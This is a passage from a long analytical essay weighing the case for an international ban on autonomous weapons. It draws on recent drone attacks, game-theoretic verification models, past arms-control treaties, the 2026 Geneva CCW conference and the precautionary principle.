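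The Blitz is also a selective example. Britain did much better against the V-1, a pilotless flying bomb that was more like today's drones than the Blitz's bombers were. Germany began launching V-1s at London in June 1944, and by late August the defences were destroying well over half of them. But Britain had a summer to improve its defences, while a terrorist attack might be over in minutes, so any lessons would help only against later attacks.

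Most places have no defences, which may matter more than how well the best defences work. Between October 2023 and January 2024, pro-Iranian militias attacked American bases in north-eastern Syria at least 83 times with drones and rockets. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry* (2024) says that these attacks injured American personnel but mentions no deaths. Later in January, a single drone got through to a base in Jordan and killed three soldiers. Drone attacks on undefended crowds have killed many more people.

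### Weapons that governments hand over

Scharre's point about guarding military-grade weapons applies only if governments want to keep them from armed groups, and several governments have chosen to supply such groups instead. In Sudan, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) have been fighting the army since 2023. The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) reports ACLED's finding that the RSF gets its drones through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates, which denies arming it. The army's drone technology comes from Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt.

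Ukraine reportedly sent about 150 FPV drones and 20 experienced operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Islamist group that overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024. UN investigators had classed HTS as a terrorist entity earlier that year. Kempkey and colleagues note that this aid probably played only a modest role, because the group had been making its own drones since 2019.

Captured drones are another source. The United States copied an Iranian Shahed to make its LUCAS drone, and analysts warn that Iran could do the same with captured American drones and pass the improvements to the Houthis or Hezbollah.

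None of these cases involved a thief or dealer taking weapons from a government warehouse. A ban might still reduce supply from state sponsors, because a government that had given up autonomous weapons would have none to give away. It would do little to stop a sponsor that refused to join.

### The deadliest drone attacks so far

The 2018 attack on the Russian base by 13 drones was impressively coordinated for its time, but Russia reported no deaths. The deadliest attacks since then did not need a swarm.

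On 5 October 2023, at least two explosions hit a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria, where about 2,000 civilians had come to watch. UN investigators verified 63 deaths, including 37 civilians, and according to most accounts they gathered, the attackers used armed drones. Reuters' *At least 100 killed in drone attack on Syrian military academy* (2023) gives a higher toll. Nobody claimed the attack, and the Syrian government blamed jihadists based in Idlib.

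In August 2024, thousands of Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority in Myanmar, were trying to cross the Naf River into Bangladesh when they were attacked with drones and mortars. In Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar* (2024), one survivor says the drones killed almost 20 people in a group of 70 to 80. Fortify Rights (2024) holds the Arakan Army, a rebel group, responsible and counts more than 100 dead from drones and shelling over two days. International IDEA's *Myanmar* (2024) reports as many as 200 dead and says the Arakan Army blames the Myanmar military. Nobody has counted the deaths from drones and shells separately.

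In Kalogi, Sudan, on 4 December 2025, missiles hit a kindergarten, then the people who came to help, and then the hospital treating the wounded. UN News' *Sudan* (2025) gives the World Health Organization's toll of 114 dead, including 63 children. Sudan Tribune (2025) reported a lower count of 79 the day after the attack, and People Daily's *Drone attacks kill over 100 civilians across war-torn Sudan's Kordofan* later gave 89. Sudan's government blames the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), according to The Citizen's *Over 100 killed in attacks on Sudan kindergarten and hospital*. A local official told Sudan Tribune that a single drone had fired all three missiles.

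There is no public evidence that software chose the targets in any of these attacks. The victims were unprotected crowds, so the attackers did not need a swarm or a way to defeat air defences. So far, then, events have not contradicted Scharre's doubt about large coordinated attacks, but that offers little reassurance, because armed groups have apparently killed about a hundred people at a time without such attacks.

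### Attempts, successes and severity

Kempkey and colleagues divide the danger from catastrophic terrorism into three parts:

Expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often groups try such an attack, the success rate is the share of attempts that work, and severity is the harm each successful attack does. The formula multiplies the three, so the total rises or falls in proportion to each.

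In Sudan, for example, ACLED recorded at least 2,670 deaths from drones in 2025, according to PBS News' *Drone strikes have killed more than 1,000 civilians in Sudan this year*. ACLED's figures cover both sides and include combatants. Deaths rose by 600% in a year while drone attacks rose by 81%, so the average attack killed almost four times as many people. Most of the increase in deaths therefore came from attacks that succeeded more often or killed more people when they did. In the first four months of 2026, drones killed at least 880 civilians, more than 80% of all civilian deaths in the war, according to UN Geneva's *Armed drones leading cause of civilian death in Sudan war* (2026).

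Autonomy could raise the success rate of attacks by making jamming less effective, but that rate cannot exceed 100%. Suppose a group attempts ten attacks a year, half succeed, and each success kills four people, for an expected toll of 20 deaths a year. Perfect reliability would raise the toll to 40. If autonomy instead let the same people launch 20 times as many drones in each attack, and each drone were as deadly as before, the toll would be 400. In practice, the increase would be smaller because some drones would hit the same target and people would run for cover.

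Autonomy could therefore change severity more than any other factor, which is Russell's scalability argument in another form. Severity is also the factor with the least evidence behind it. Kempkey and colleagues think the skills that fighters now bring home from wars mainly raise the success rate. They consider an increase in severity unlikely for now, but a "realistic possibility" if AI-guided swarms spread in the same way. By 2025, Ukrainian units were using software that let one operator choose a target while several drones coordinated the attack. Kempkey and colleagues know of no swarm in operational use that selects targets without any human input.

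### Whether simpler means would do as well

Critics can accept all of this and still doubt that autonomy matters much, because a group can kill many people without a drone. Scharre made a version of this substitution argument when he compared hobby drones to the cars that terrorists drive into crowds. CSIS found that guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Terrorists are often cautious about technology, since a failed experiment costs money and can expose the group to the police.

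The death tolls support the critics:

| Attack | Means | People killed |
|---|---|---|
| Homs, 2023 | Drones, by most accounts | 63 verified; at least 100 in early reports |
| Naf River, 2024 | Drones and shelling | More than 100, perhaps 200 |
| Kalogi, 2025 | Drone | 79 to 114 |
| Nice, 2016 | Lorry driven into a crowd | 86 |
| Mogadishu, 2017 | Lorry bomb | Almost 600 |
| United States, 11 September 2001 | Hijacked airliners | 2,977 |

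One man with a lorry in Nice killed about as many people as the drone in Kalogi, and the Mogadishu bomb killed several times more. The table shows that nobody has yet used drones to do something armed groups could not do before. It compares only some of the worst attacks, so it cannot show which method is deadlier on average.

Supporters of a ban have three replies. One is that autonomous weapons can kill selectively. The drones in *Slaughterbots* kill only the people on a list, whereas a bomb kills whoever is nearby. War on the Rocks considered such swarms, aimed at civilian crowds, to be new. In The Cipher Brief's *The Cat and Mouse Game of Preventing Drone Nightmares*, Zachary Kallenborn imagines terrorists sending drones after the members of Congress who voted for a particular bill.

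Weapons that can select their victims could also make attempts at mass killing more frequent. Kempkey and colleagues observe that groups with close ties to local people avoid indiscriminate massacres, because they depend on those people for recruits and money. A weapon that spared their supporters would remove this restraint. However, the evidence that drones can attack people selectively is still weak, so a group could not rely on them to spare particular people.

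The second reply is that an attacker could stay anonymous. The Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021) lists the difficulty of attribution among the risks of autonomous weapons. A suicide bomber leaves a body and a gunman may be arrested, but the person who launched a drone can be far away. Without a radio signal to trace, investigators have one less clue. The Homs attack suggests that this danger is real, since the UN inquiry could not determine who was responsible.

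But anonymity did not prevent retaliation. Syrian and Russian forces struck about 2,300 sites in north-western Syria that October, and about 120,000 people fled. The inquiry called the strikes an apparent campaign of revenge. A group that cared about its own region would have had reason to fear such a response even if nobody could prove its guilt. Piloted drones also offer much of the same anonymity, and many terrorists want credit for their attacks.

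The most persuasive reply is that a very large drone swarm could kill far more people than lorries or rifles. Those have been available for decades, so governments have a good idea of how much harm they do. The discussion of *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes this as somewhat reassuring, but argues that a drone swarm is the only thing besides a nuclear weapon that fits in a shipping container and could threaten a meaningful fraction of a large city. If so, past death tolls are a poor guide to the harm a swarm could do. The same discussion allows that getting such a weapon might be much harder for terrorists than driving into a crowd.

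### Who could afford it and organise it

In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed adoption-capacity theory to explain why some armed forces adopt a new weapon and others do not. According to the theory, an organisation needs access to the technology, the money to buy the weapon in useful numbers, and the ability to change how it recruits, trains and fights. Buying enough weapons is easier if the parts come from the civilian market. Horowitz expects old organisations with settled habits to find it harder to change how they work than young ones that are used to experimenting.

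Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and organization, and few navies operate them well. Suicide bombing costs very little, so money cannot explain why some groups took it up and others did not. Al-Qaeda and Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers built units and training around it. The Provisional IRA, which already had methods that worked and members skilled in them, never adopted it.

A few autonomous drones would be cheap, as suicide bombing is, but a mass attack would be expensive. The Hornet reportedly costs $6,000, and 10,000 drones at that price would cost $60 million. Islamic State could have afforded that in 2015, but a small cell could not. Russell expects the price to fall a great deal. If it does, organisation would become the main obstacle.

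Autonomy makes organising an attack easier because the group no longer has to find and train thousands of pilots, but it would still have to acquire, store and maintain a large arsenal without informers or satellites detecting it. CSIS similarly argues that AI in general may improve a terrorist group's plans but "does not replace organizational infrastructure". The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and a wish to kill on a huge scale, but its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people. In September 2026, analysts told Ruberry that the global jihadist movement could no longer mount an operation as sophisticated as the 2001 attacks, although they worried about what new technology might make possible (*Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones*, 2026).

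A state sponsor such as Iran can remove much of this difficulty. The groups most able to launch a mass attack with autonomous drones are therefore those with territory, money and a government behind them. Terrorists like those in the film, who strike without warning and disappear, have much less capacity. Groups that control territory also have more to lose from retaliation, which may deter some of them, although it has not stopped drone attacks on civilians in Sudan.

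Premise 5 is plausible for a well-funded group with a sponsor, if somebody first mass-produces the weapons. Lorries and bombs remain the more likely way for a small cell to kill many people. No armed group has yet killed thousands with drones of any kind, so the strong version of the premise depends on Russell's reasoning about scale rather than experience.

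## Whether a ban could be agreed and would hold

Premise 6 is that a ban would reduce the dangers of autonomous weapons with acceptable drawbacks. This would require rival governments to sign the ban and keep to it, even though each might gain by cheating.

### Why rivals arm when both would prefer restraint

Suppose two equally strong states are deciding whether to build autonomous weapons. The table gives each state's score for each outcome. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

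| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A arms | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by restraining. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by restraining. Whatever B does, A does better by arming, and the same is true for B. Both therefore arm and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to restrain does not solve it, because each state still gains by breaking the promise.

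Inspections could solve it. Let q be the probability that one state catches the other cheating in time, before the cheat has gained an advantage. Both states then arm and get 2. A cheat therefore gets 2 with probability q and 4 with probability 1 − q:

2q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 2q

A state that keeps its promise gets 3, so restraint is the better choice if 3 > 4 − 2q, that is, if q is greater than one half.

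The chance of detection, q, needed to deter cheating depends on how much a cheat could gain. If arming alone is worth 6 instead of 4, a cheat can expect 6 − 4q, and q has to exceed three quarters to make cheating worse than complying. If arming alone is worth only 3.5, q has to exceed only one third. A ban on a weapon that could decide a war therefore needs much better inspections than a ban on one that is merely useful.

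Even good inspections don't remove the need for trust. Suppose q is 0.8. If B is honest, A gets 3 by being honest too and can expect only 2.4 by cheating. But if A believes B is about to cheat, A can expect 1.8 by staying honest and 2 by arming. So suspicion could destroy the treaty even if neither government had planned to break it.

The game leaves out third countries and assumes that both states prefer mutual restraint to an open race. A government that expects to win may prefer the race, and better inspections would give it no reason to sign a ban.

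### Why cheating would be hard to catch

Arms control has often relied on things that inspectors can measure. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts built a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable measurement exists for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

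A piloted drone and an autonomous one can have identical parts. SkyFall's test drone locks onto a person and waits for an order, and a small change to its program would let it proceed without one. An army could load that change onto thousands of drones just before a war, or delete it just before an inspection. Other countries might find out eventually, but q includes only the cheating they catch in time.

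In an interview with Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, Scharre said that governments can count a rival's aeroplanes and tanks but can't easily tell whose swarming software is better. A state might therefore wrongly suspect that a rival has a dangerous lead, and that suspicion could end a treaty.

Cheating would still leave some traces. An army that plans to depend on autonomous drones has to test them and train soldiers to use them, and some of the engineers might talk. Once the drones are in combat, the enemy can examine the wreckage, as Ukraine did in Zaporizhzhia.

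A treaty might require every attack drone to have a radio or fibre-optic link and forbid computers powerful enough to recognise targets, and inspectors could check the hardware for both. But a drone can have a link that no pilot uses, and terminal guidance, which steers a drone onto a target a person has already chosen, needs the same kind of computer. A rule strict enough to work would also ban many drones whose targets people choose.

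In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that weapons keep a sealed record of what the operator saw and ordered in every attack. The army would calculate a hash, a short code that would no longer match the record if anyone altered it, and send it to an international agency. If another country later alleged that a strike had been autonomous, the army would hand over the record and the agency would check it against the code. The agency would see only the disputed records, so most military information would stay secret.

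This could show that a person had ordered a particular strike. It would not reveal a hidden stock of drones without recorders, and a government at war might refuse to hand anything over. It is also much more useful for settling accusations after an attack than for warning of one.

Factory inspections could give earlier warning. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants as well as military sites. Similar visits could uncover a factory making small armed drones by the million, which is what Russell most wants to prevent. But Russia and Ukraine already make piloted drones on that scale, and inspectors could not be sure that those drones would stay piloted. Factory visits would work well only if the treaty also limited the number of piloted drones, which would require countries to give up far more than most advocates of a ban propose.

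Few governments would let inspectors read their targeting software, because a rival might learn how to defeat it. Even if they did, an army could install a different version after the inspectors left.

The least demanding proposal is confidence-building measures, in which countries share information without accepting limits on their weapons. They might announce large tests or explain how they approve new weapons. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control itself and that such measures could come first. The measures might reduce suspicion, but they would not stop a government that had decided to cheat.

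Nobody can estimate q precisely. It is probably higher for robotic submarines, which few shipyards can build, than for small drones. Even with submarines, inspectors would find it easier to count hulls than to check how the software chooses targets.

### What made earlier bans hold or fail

In 1899 a peace conference in The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons or by similar new methods. No country yet had an effective bomber, so the ban was early in much the way the 2015 signatories wanted theirs to be. An American delegate, Captain William Crozier, persuaded the conference to limit the ban to five years, arguing that later aircraft might be accurate enough to shorten wars. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, aircraft looked more useful, and Germany, France and Russia did not join. The renewed ban also stopped applying once a country that had not accepted it entered a war,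 so it restrained no country in the First World War.

Between the world wars, governments tried to regulate submarines without banning them. Agreements of 1930 and 1936 required a submarine's crew to bring the people on a merchant ship to safety before sinking it. More than 40 states, including Germany, accepted this rule. But a submarine had to surface to follow it, which made the submarine easy to hit, and the merchant ship could radio for help. A German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning on the day Britain declared war in 1939. The United States ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

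The rule that submarines must warn merchant ships before sinking them failed because obeying it took away most of the submarine's military value. Sinkings were easy to detect, but Britain had no good way to punish Germany in kind because Germany had few merchant ships at sea. A rule that a pilot must approve every drone strike would have a similar weakness, because obeying it under heavy jamming could make the drone useless.

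The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no system of inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then expanded its germ-weapons programme, much of it under cover of civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments got their first detailed account of the programme from a scientist who defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. The convention survived this cheating partly because germ weapons act slowly and are hard to aim, so most armies had little use for them.

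Advocates of an early ban often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which CCW members adopted before the weapons were in wide use, though a Chinese company was already advertising one. The protocol covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies could keep the lasers they valued most, for measuring distances and guiding bombs, and a country that cheated would have gained very little.

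The 1997 landmine treaty banned a weapon that armies had used for decades. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left. Al-Monitor attributes the withdrawals to Russian threats. The treaty does not let a country leave during a war, so Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

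| Agreement | Military value of what states gave up | Could others see a breach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Low at first, then high | Yes | Lapsed, and major powers did not renew it |
| Submarine rules, 1930 and 1936 | High | Yes | Collapsed in the Second World War |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Low for most armies | Rarely | Still in force despite Soviet cheating |
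| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | Probably, from injuries | Has held |
| Anti-personnel landmines, 1997 | Moderate, but high for Russia's neighbours | Usually | Has mostly held; five recent withdrawals |

In these five cases, military value explains the results better than the ease of detecting a breach. This suggests a complete ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to agree and maintain, because armies want these weapons more as jamming improves. The 1899 ban also suggests that acting early is not enough, since governments may let an early promise lapse if the weapon later becomes valuable.

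### What a treaty could do about armed groups

Boko Haram and the Mexican cartels would not be parties to a treaty between states and would probably ignore it. Some armed groups accept limits. Since 2000, more than 50 have signed a pledge with Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, to give up anti-personnel mines. But these are mostly groups that want foreign governments to take them seriously, and the groups most likely to massacre civilians rarely care about that.

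A treaty could do more by shrinking the supply. After most countries stopped making and selling landmines under the landmine treaty, armed groups found it harder to get factory-made ones, and many partly replaced them by building their own. In several recent years, home-made mines have caused more casualties than any other type.

Autonomous drones are harder to improvise than mines, so losing factory-made drones might hurt armed groups more than losing factory-made mines. The groups could still convert small numbers of hobby drones, but Russell's case for a ban depends on preventing millions of drones. The benefit would also depend on which countries joined. A treaty without Iran, for example, would not bind the Houthis' most likely supplier of autonomous drones.

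In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute says that some autonomous weapons are easy for individuals and criminal groups to buy "or even to create". She was arguing that delay is dangerous. But if groups can make good autonomous weapons without help from state factories, a treaty between states would do less to stop them.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

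Supporters of a treaty had made some progress before the CCW's review conference. The chair of the convention's expert group told a United Nations meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. According to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*, the group's text defines lethal autonomous weapons and affirms the need for meaningful human control, but campaigners thought it did too little about weapons designed to strike people.

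An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described these weapons as systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Because of the word "can", this wording could cover a drone with an autonomous mode even if its pilot never used that mode. That would make it harder for an army to evade the rules by turning the mode off. But a ban with this wording would also cover far more drones, so armies would have more reason to resist it.

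In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, as Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. A protocol to the CCW is a binding treaty, and the convention already has five. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee, then suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

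On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations on "an instrument", which could be a set of voluntary guidelines. The five were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). At the conference in November, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that, in the words of its headline, "support" a binding instrument. Jurist describes the same states as supporting or open to negotiating one.

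In the CCW a large majority is not enough, because any of the 128 parties can block a decision. Russia held up the conference on its first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of discussions on voluntary guidelines, according to NPR. The most detailed account of what followed is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. It describes how the text became weaker over the last two days:

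| Time | State of the text |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | All the main parts in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
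| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that the delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. In diplomacy, a government that agrees to negotiate implies that it is trying to reach a deal, but it can agree to elaborate a text without promising to accept the result.

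A mandate to "elaborate" an instrument can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the assembly adopted that convention in 2024. But that committee was set up to write a treaty, whereas the CCW's expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument before governments decide whether it should be binding.

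Accounts of the American role differ. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, cites diplomats who thought Russia was stalling while the Americans were looking for a compromise. It lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, and Ukraine, China and Iran among those that supported or would accept a new protocol.

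China's willingness may not mean much. In 2018 it proposed defining autonomous weapons so narrowly that a weapon would count only if, among other things, nobody could stop it after launch and it could teach itself new behaviour. A ban using that definition would leave nearly every drone now in use legal. Ukraine's position is more surprising because it depends so heavily on drones, although agreeing to negotiate is much easier than giving up a particular weapon.

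The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but said people could see the glass as half full or half empty (ABC News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The mandate is some progress, since the expert group's previous task was only to formulate "elements" of an instrument. However, Russia and the United States can block the instrument in 2028 just as they blocked negotiations in 2026.

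### Routes outside the convention

Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. Campaigners drew the same conclusion in 2021, when the previous review conference also failed to start negotiations. UNA-UK, a British group that supports the United Nations, said conditions resembled those that had led to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Five years later, the main proposal still went through the CCW.

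The landmine treaty began after members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed only on weak limits in May 1996. That October, Canada invited willing governments to sign a full ban by the end of 1997, and they did. A similar process on cluster munitions took 15 months. According to Bot Mutiny, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, said this was enough time to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons.

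The General Assembly offers another route because it decides by vote. It called the conference that adopted the nuclear ban treaty in 2017 with 122 votes in favour. No nuclear-armed country has joined that treaty, so it has not removed any warheads. A treaty on autonomous weapons that Russia, China and the United States ignored would do almost nothing to slow a race between them.

A ban might still have a little influence on countries that don't join it. The United States never joined the landmine treaty but has used hardly any anti-personnel mines since 1991, though in 2024 it agreed to send some to Ukraine. Public disapproval may discourage a country from using a weapon it can do without, but it is much less effective once the weapon seems necessary.

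A treaty among willing states could do more about the spread of these weapons, provided the main drone exporters joined. In October, Israel voted against negotiations, and Turkey reportedly wants a non-binding agreement. Without them, members would mostly be promising not to sell weapons that other countries would keep selling.

The United States and China could also make a separate agreement. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to American officials, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed human control of autonomous weapons in the week of the Geneva conference. A deal between two countries would at least match the game above, but each would still have difficulty checking the other's software.

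### Narrower measures

Premise 6 is weak when applied to a total ban, because the states that matter most can refuse to sign and could cheat if they did. Scharre told Rodriguez that he thinks a total ban is unrealistic given what armies stand to gain from the weapons. A narrower measure would do less good, but governments might have less reason to reject it or cheat.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people may be the most promising option. Armies could still use software to hunt tanks and radars, so a country would gain less by cheating, and q could be lower. The ban would cover the drones in *Slaughterbots* and Ukraine's 2024 test against soldiers.

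A ban only on autonomous weapons that target people would be even harder to verify than a full ban, because a drone that may legally hunt trucks needs only a different target list to hunt people. It would also still allow attacks on trucks and cars, even though these kill the people inside. Investigators would have to rely mostly on wreckage and on patterns in who was killed. The ban would probably work better as a way to make commanders fear prosecution than as a guarantee that the capability does not exist.

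Governments could also agree on rules for behaviour that others can see. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships and aircraft should act when they met at sea, which helped prevent dangerous incidents without limiting the size of either navy. Rivals could similarly agree to keep armed drones a certain distance from each other's ships or borders. Radar can measure that distance, so nobody would need to inspect the drones' software. Such rules would reduce the risk of an accidental clash but would not affect armed groups.

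Controls on parts target the spread of these weapons to armed groups more directly. The main international agreement on missile exports is strictest about systems that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, far beyond the capability of a small attack drone. Governments could add target-recognition software or small computers to their own export control lists, but factories and farms use the same products. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in 2022, yet Ukrainian investigators found its modules in Russian drones four years later.

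Explosives and detonators are better candidates for control than ordinary drone parts, because hobbyists don't need them and most countries already regulate them. Sellers of ordinary parts could also report unusually large orders. Neither measure would stop a group from building ten drones, but a group that wanted ten thousand would have to make many purchases without anyone noticing.

### Limits set by companies

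A company that refuses to make a weapon faces much the same problem as a state that holds back alone. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that grew into the Maven Smart System. Other companies continued the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to develop AI for weapons. The Chinese drone maker DJI suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine in 2022, but both armies kept buying its drones through other sellers.

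The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was a harder test. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence but argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to control them.

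The government responded to Anthropic's refusal by cutting off its business with the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within about a day, and seven companies had agreements by May, so the refusal did not leave the Pentagon short of suppliers.

A refusal by the companies with the most advanced language models would also do little about the cheapest autonomous weapons. The Molniya that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia carried a small commercial computer, and recognising a propane tank does not require a model like Claude. The companies have more influence over systems that help commanders choose targets or direct many drones at once, because these systems can depend on models that only a few firms make.

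The limit would have little effect unless all of those firms accepted it, and each would fear losing contracts to the others. Congress could remove that fear by writing the limit into law, since a firm could then refuse an order for an illegal weapon without losing it to an American competitor. But the law would not apply to Russian or Chinese suppliers.

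## Whether an uncertain catastrophe justifies acting early

Premise 7 is that the remaining uncertainty is no reason to wait. Nobody knows how likely a mass killing with autonomous weapons is, or how much a ban would do to prevent one. Philosophers and economists have argued about such decisions for decades, mostly in debates over pollution and climate change. Some would estimate the odds as well as they can, while others would follow a rule that doesn't require them.

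### The break-even calculation

The expected-value approach weighs each outcome by its probability. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe without a ban, H the harm it would do, r the share of that chance a ban would remove, and C the cost of the ban. A ban is worth its cost if:

p × r × H > C

Suppose hypothetically that the catastrophe would kill 100,000 people, and that the ban would lead to 500 deaths because some soldiers and civilians would lose protection the weapons could have given them. If the ban removes a quarter of the chance of catastrophe (r = 0.25), it prevents as many expected deaths as it causes when p, the chance of catastrophe without a ban, is 500 ÷ (0.25 × 100,000), or 2%. If it removes only a twentieth (r = 0.05), p has to be 10%.

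Doubt about whether a ban would work therefore matters as much as doubt about the threat. Someone who thinks a ban would be five times less effective than advocates believe has as much reason to hesitate as someone who thinks the catastrophe is five times less likely. The 2015 letter described the danger vividly but did not estimate how much a ban would reduce it.

The value of r can even be negative. If only scrupulous governments comply, their less scrupulous rivals gain an advantage and may become more willing to attack. A high p then weakens the case for the ban, because the ban adds to a danger that is already large. If a government thought r was equally likely to be 0.3 or −0.1, it would use the average, 0.1, and the break-even p would be 5%.

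Multiplying the averages of p and r can mislead, though, if the two are connected. Bans have tended to fail when the weapon was very useful to armies, and a weapon that could cause a catastrophe may well be one that armies badly want. Suppose two possibilities are equally likely. In one, the weapons are formidable, so p is 18% but r is only 0.05. In the other, they are mediocre, so p is 2% and r is 0.45. The averages are 10% and 0.25, and multiplying them suggests that the ban would save 2,500 lives. But it would save 900 in either case, which is still more than 500, but by a much smaller margin.

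The formula also doesn't account for who bears C and who benefits. Ukrainian soldiers might bear much of it, while the people a ban saved could live anywhere. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to adding up harms and benefits without considering who receives them, or whether people accepted a risk or had it imposed on them.

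H is hard to estimate too, because a catastrophe can do more harm through people's reactions than it does directly. For example, the wars that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed many times more people than the attacks did. A swarm attack on a capital could likewise lead to a war that killed far more people than the swarm.

### What the precautionary principle asks for

Decision theorists speak of "risk" when they know the probabilities, as in a casino, and of "uncertainty" when they know what might happen but not how likely it is. Autonomous weapons fall mostly under uncertainty, because no armed group has launched thousands of them and there is no frequency from which to calculate p. Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating such decisions as if they were bets in a casino. A break-even figure is still useful, because a government can judge whether the probability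 is above or below 2% without estimating it exactly.

The precautionary principle is meant to guide decisions when even rough estimates are unreliable. Its best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, says that governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A 1998 conference at Wingspread in the United States produced a stronger version, which says that people should take precautions even if they have not fully established cause and effect, and that those who want to carry out a risky activity should have to prove it safe.

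*The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a memorandum for CCW delegates from the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, claims that the precautionary principle "applies perfectly to this situation". That is too strong, because the Rio version covers only cost-effective measures, and nobody can tell whether a ban is cost-effective without some idea of r and C.

The Rio version answers one common argument for delay. According to Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, sceptics have used uncertainty to prevent "hasty decisions" on autonomous weapons, asking for more research because better technology might comply with the laws of war. But the Rio version only rules out uncertainty as an excuse. Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that people who take no precautions still conform to it if they give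 some other reason. Hegseth's reason for speed was that losing a race would be worse than using imperfect AI, so he could accept the Rio version without changing anything.

The Wingspread version would demand much more from him, since the Pentagon would have to show that its weapons were safe before fielding them. International law already has a procedure that could include such a requirement. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges member states to check whether a new weapon would be illegal. Bhuta and Pantazopoulos, in *Autonomy and uncertainty*, suggest that these reviews could draw on principles from environmental law to deal with machines whose behaviour is hard to predict. The United States has not ratified the protocol, although it reviews its weapons anyway. Each country conducts its own reviews, usually in secret.

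### Manson's three parts

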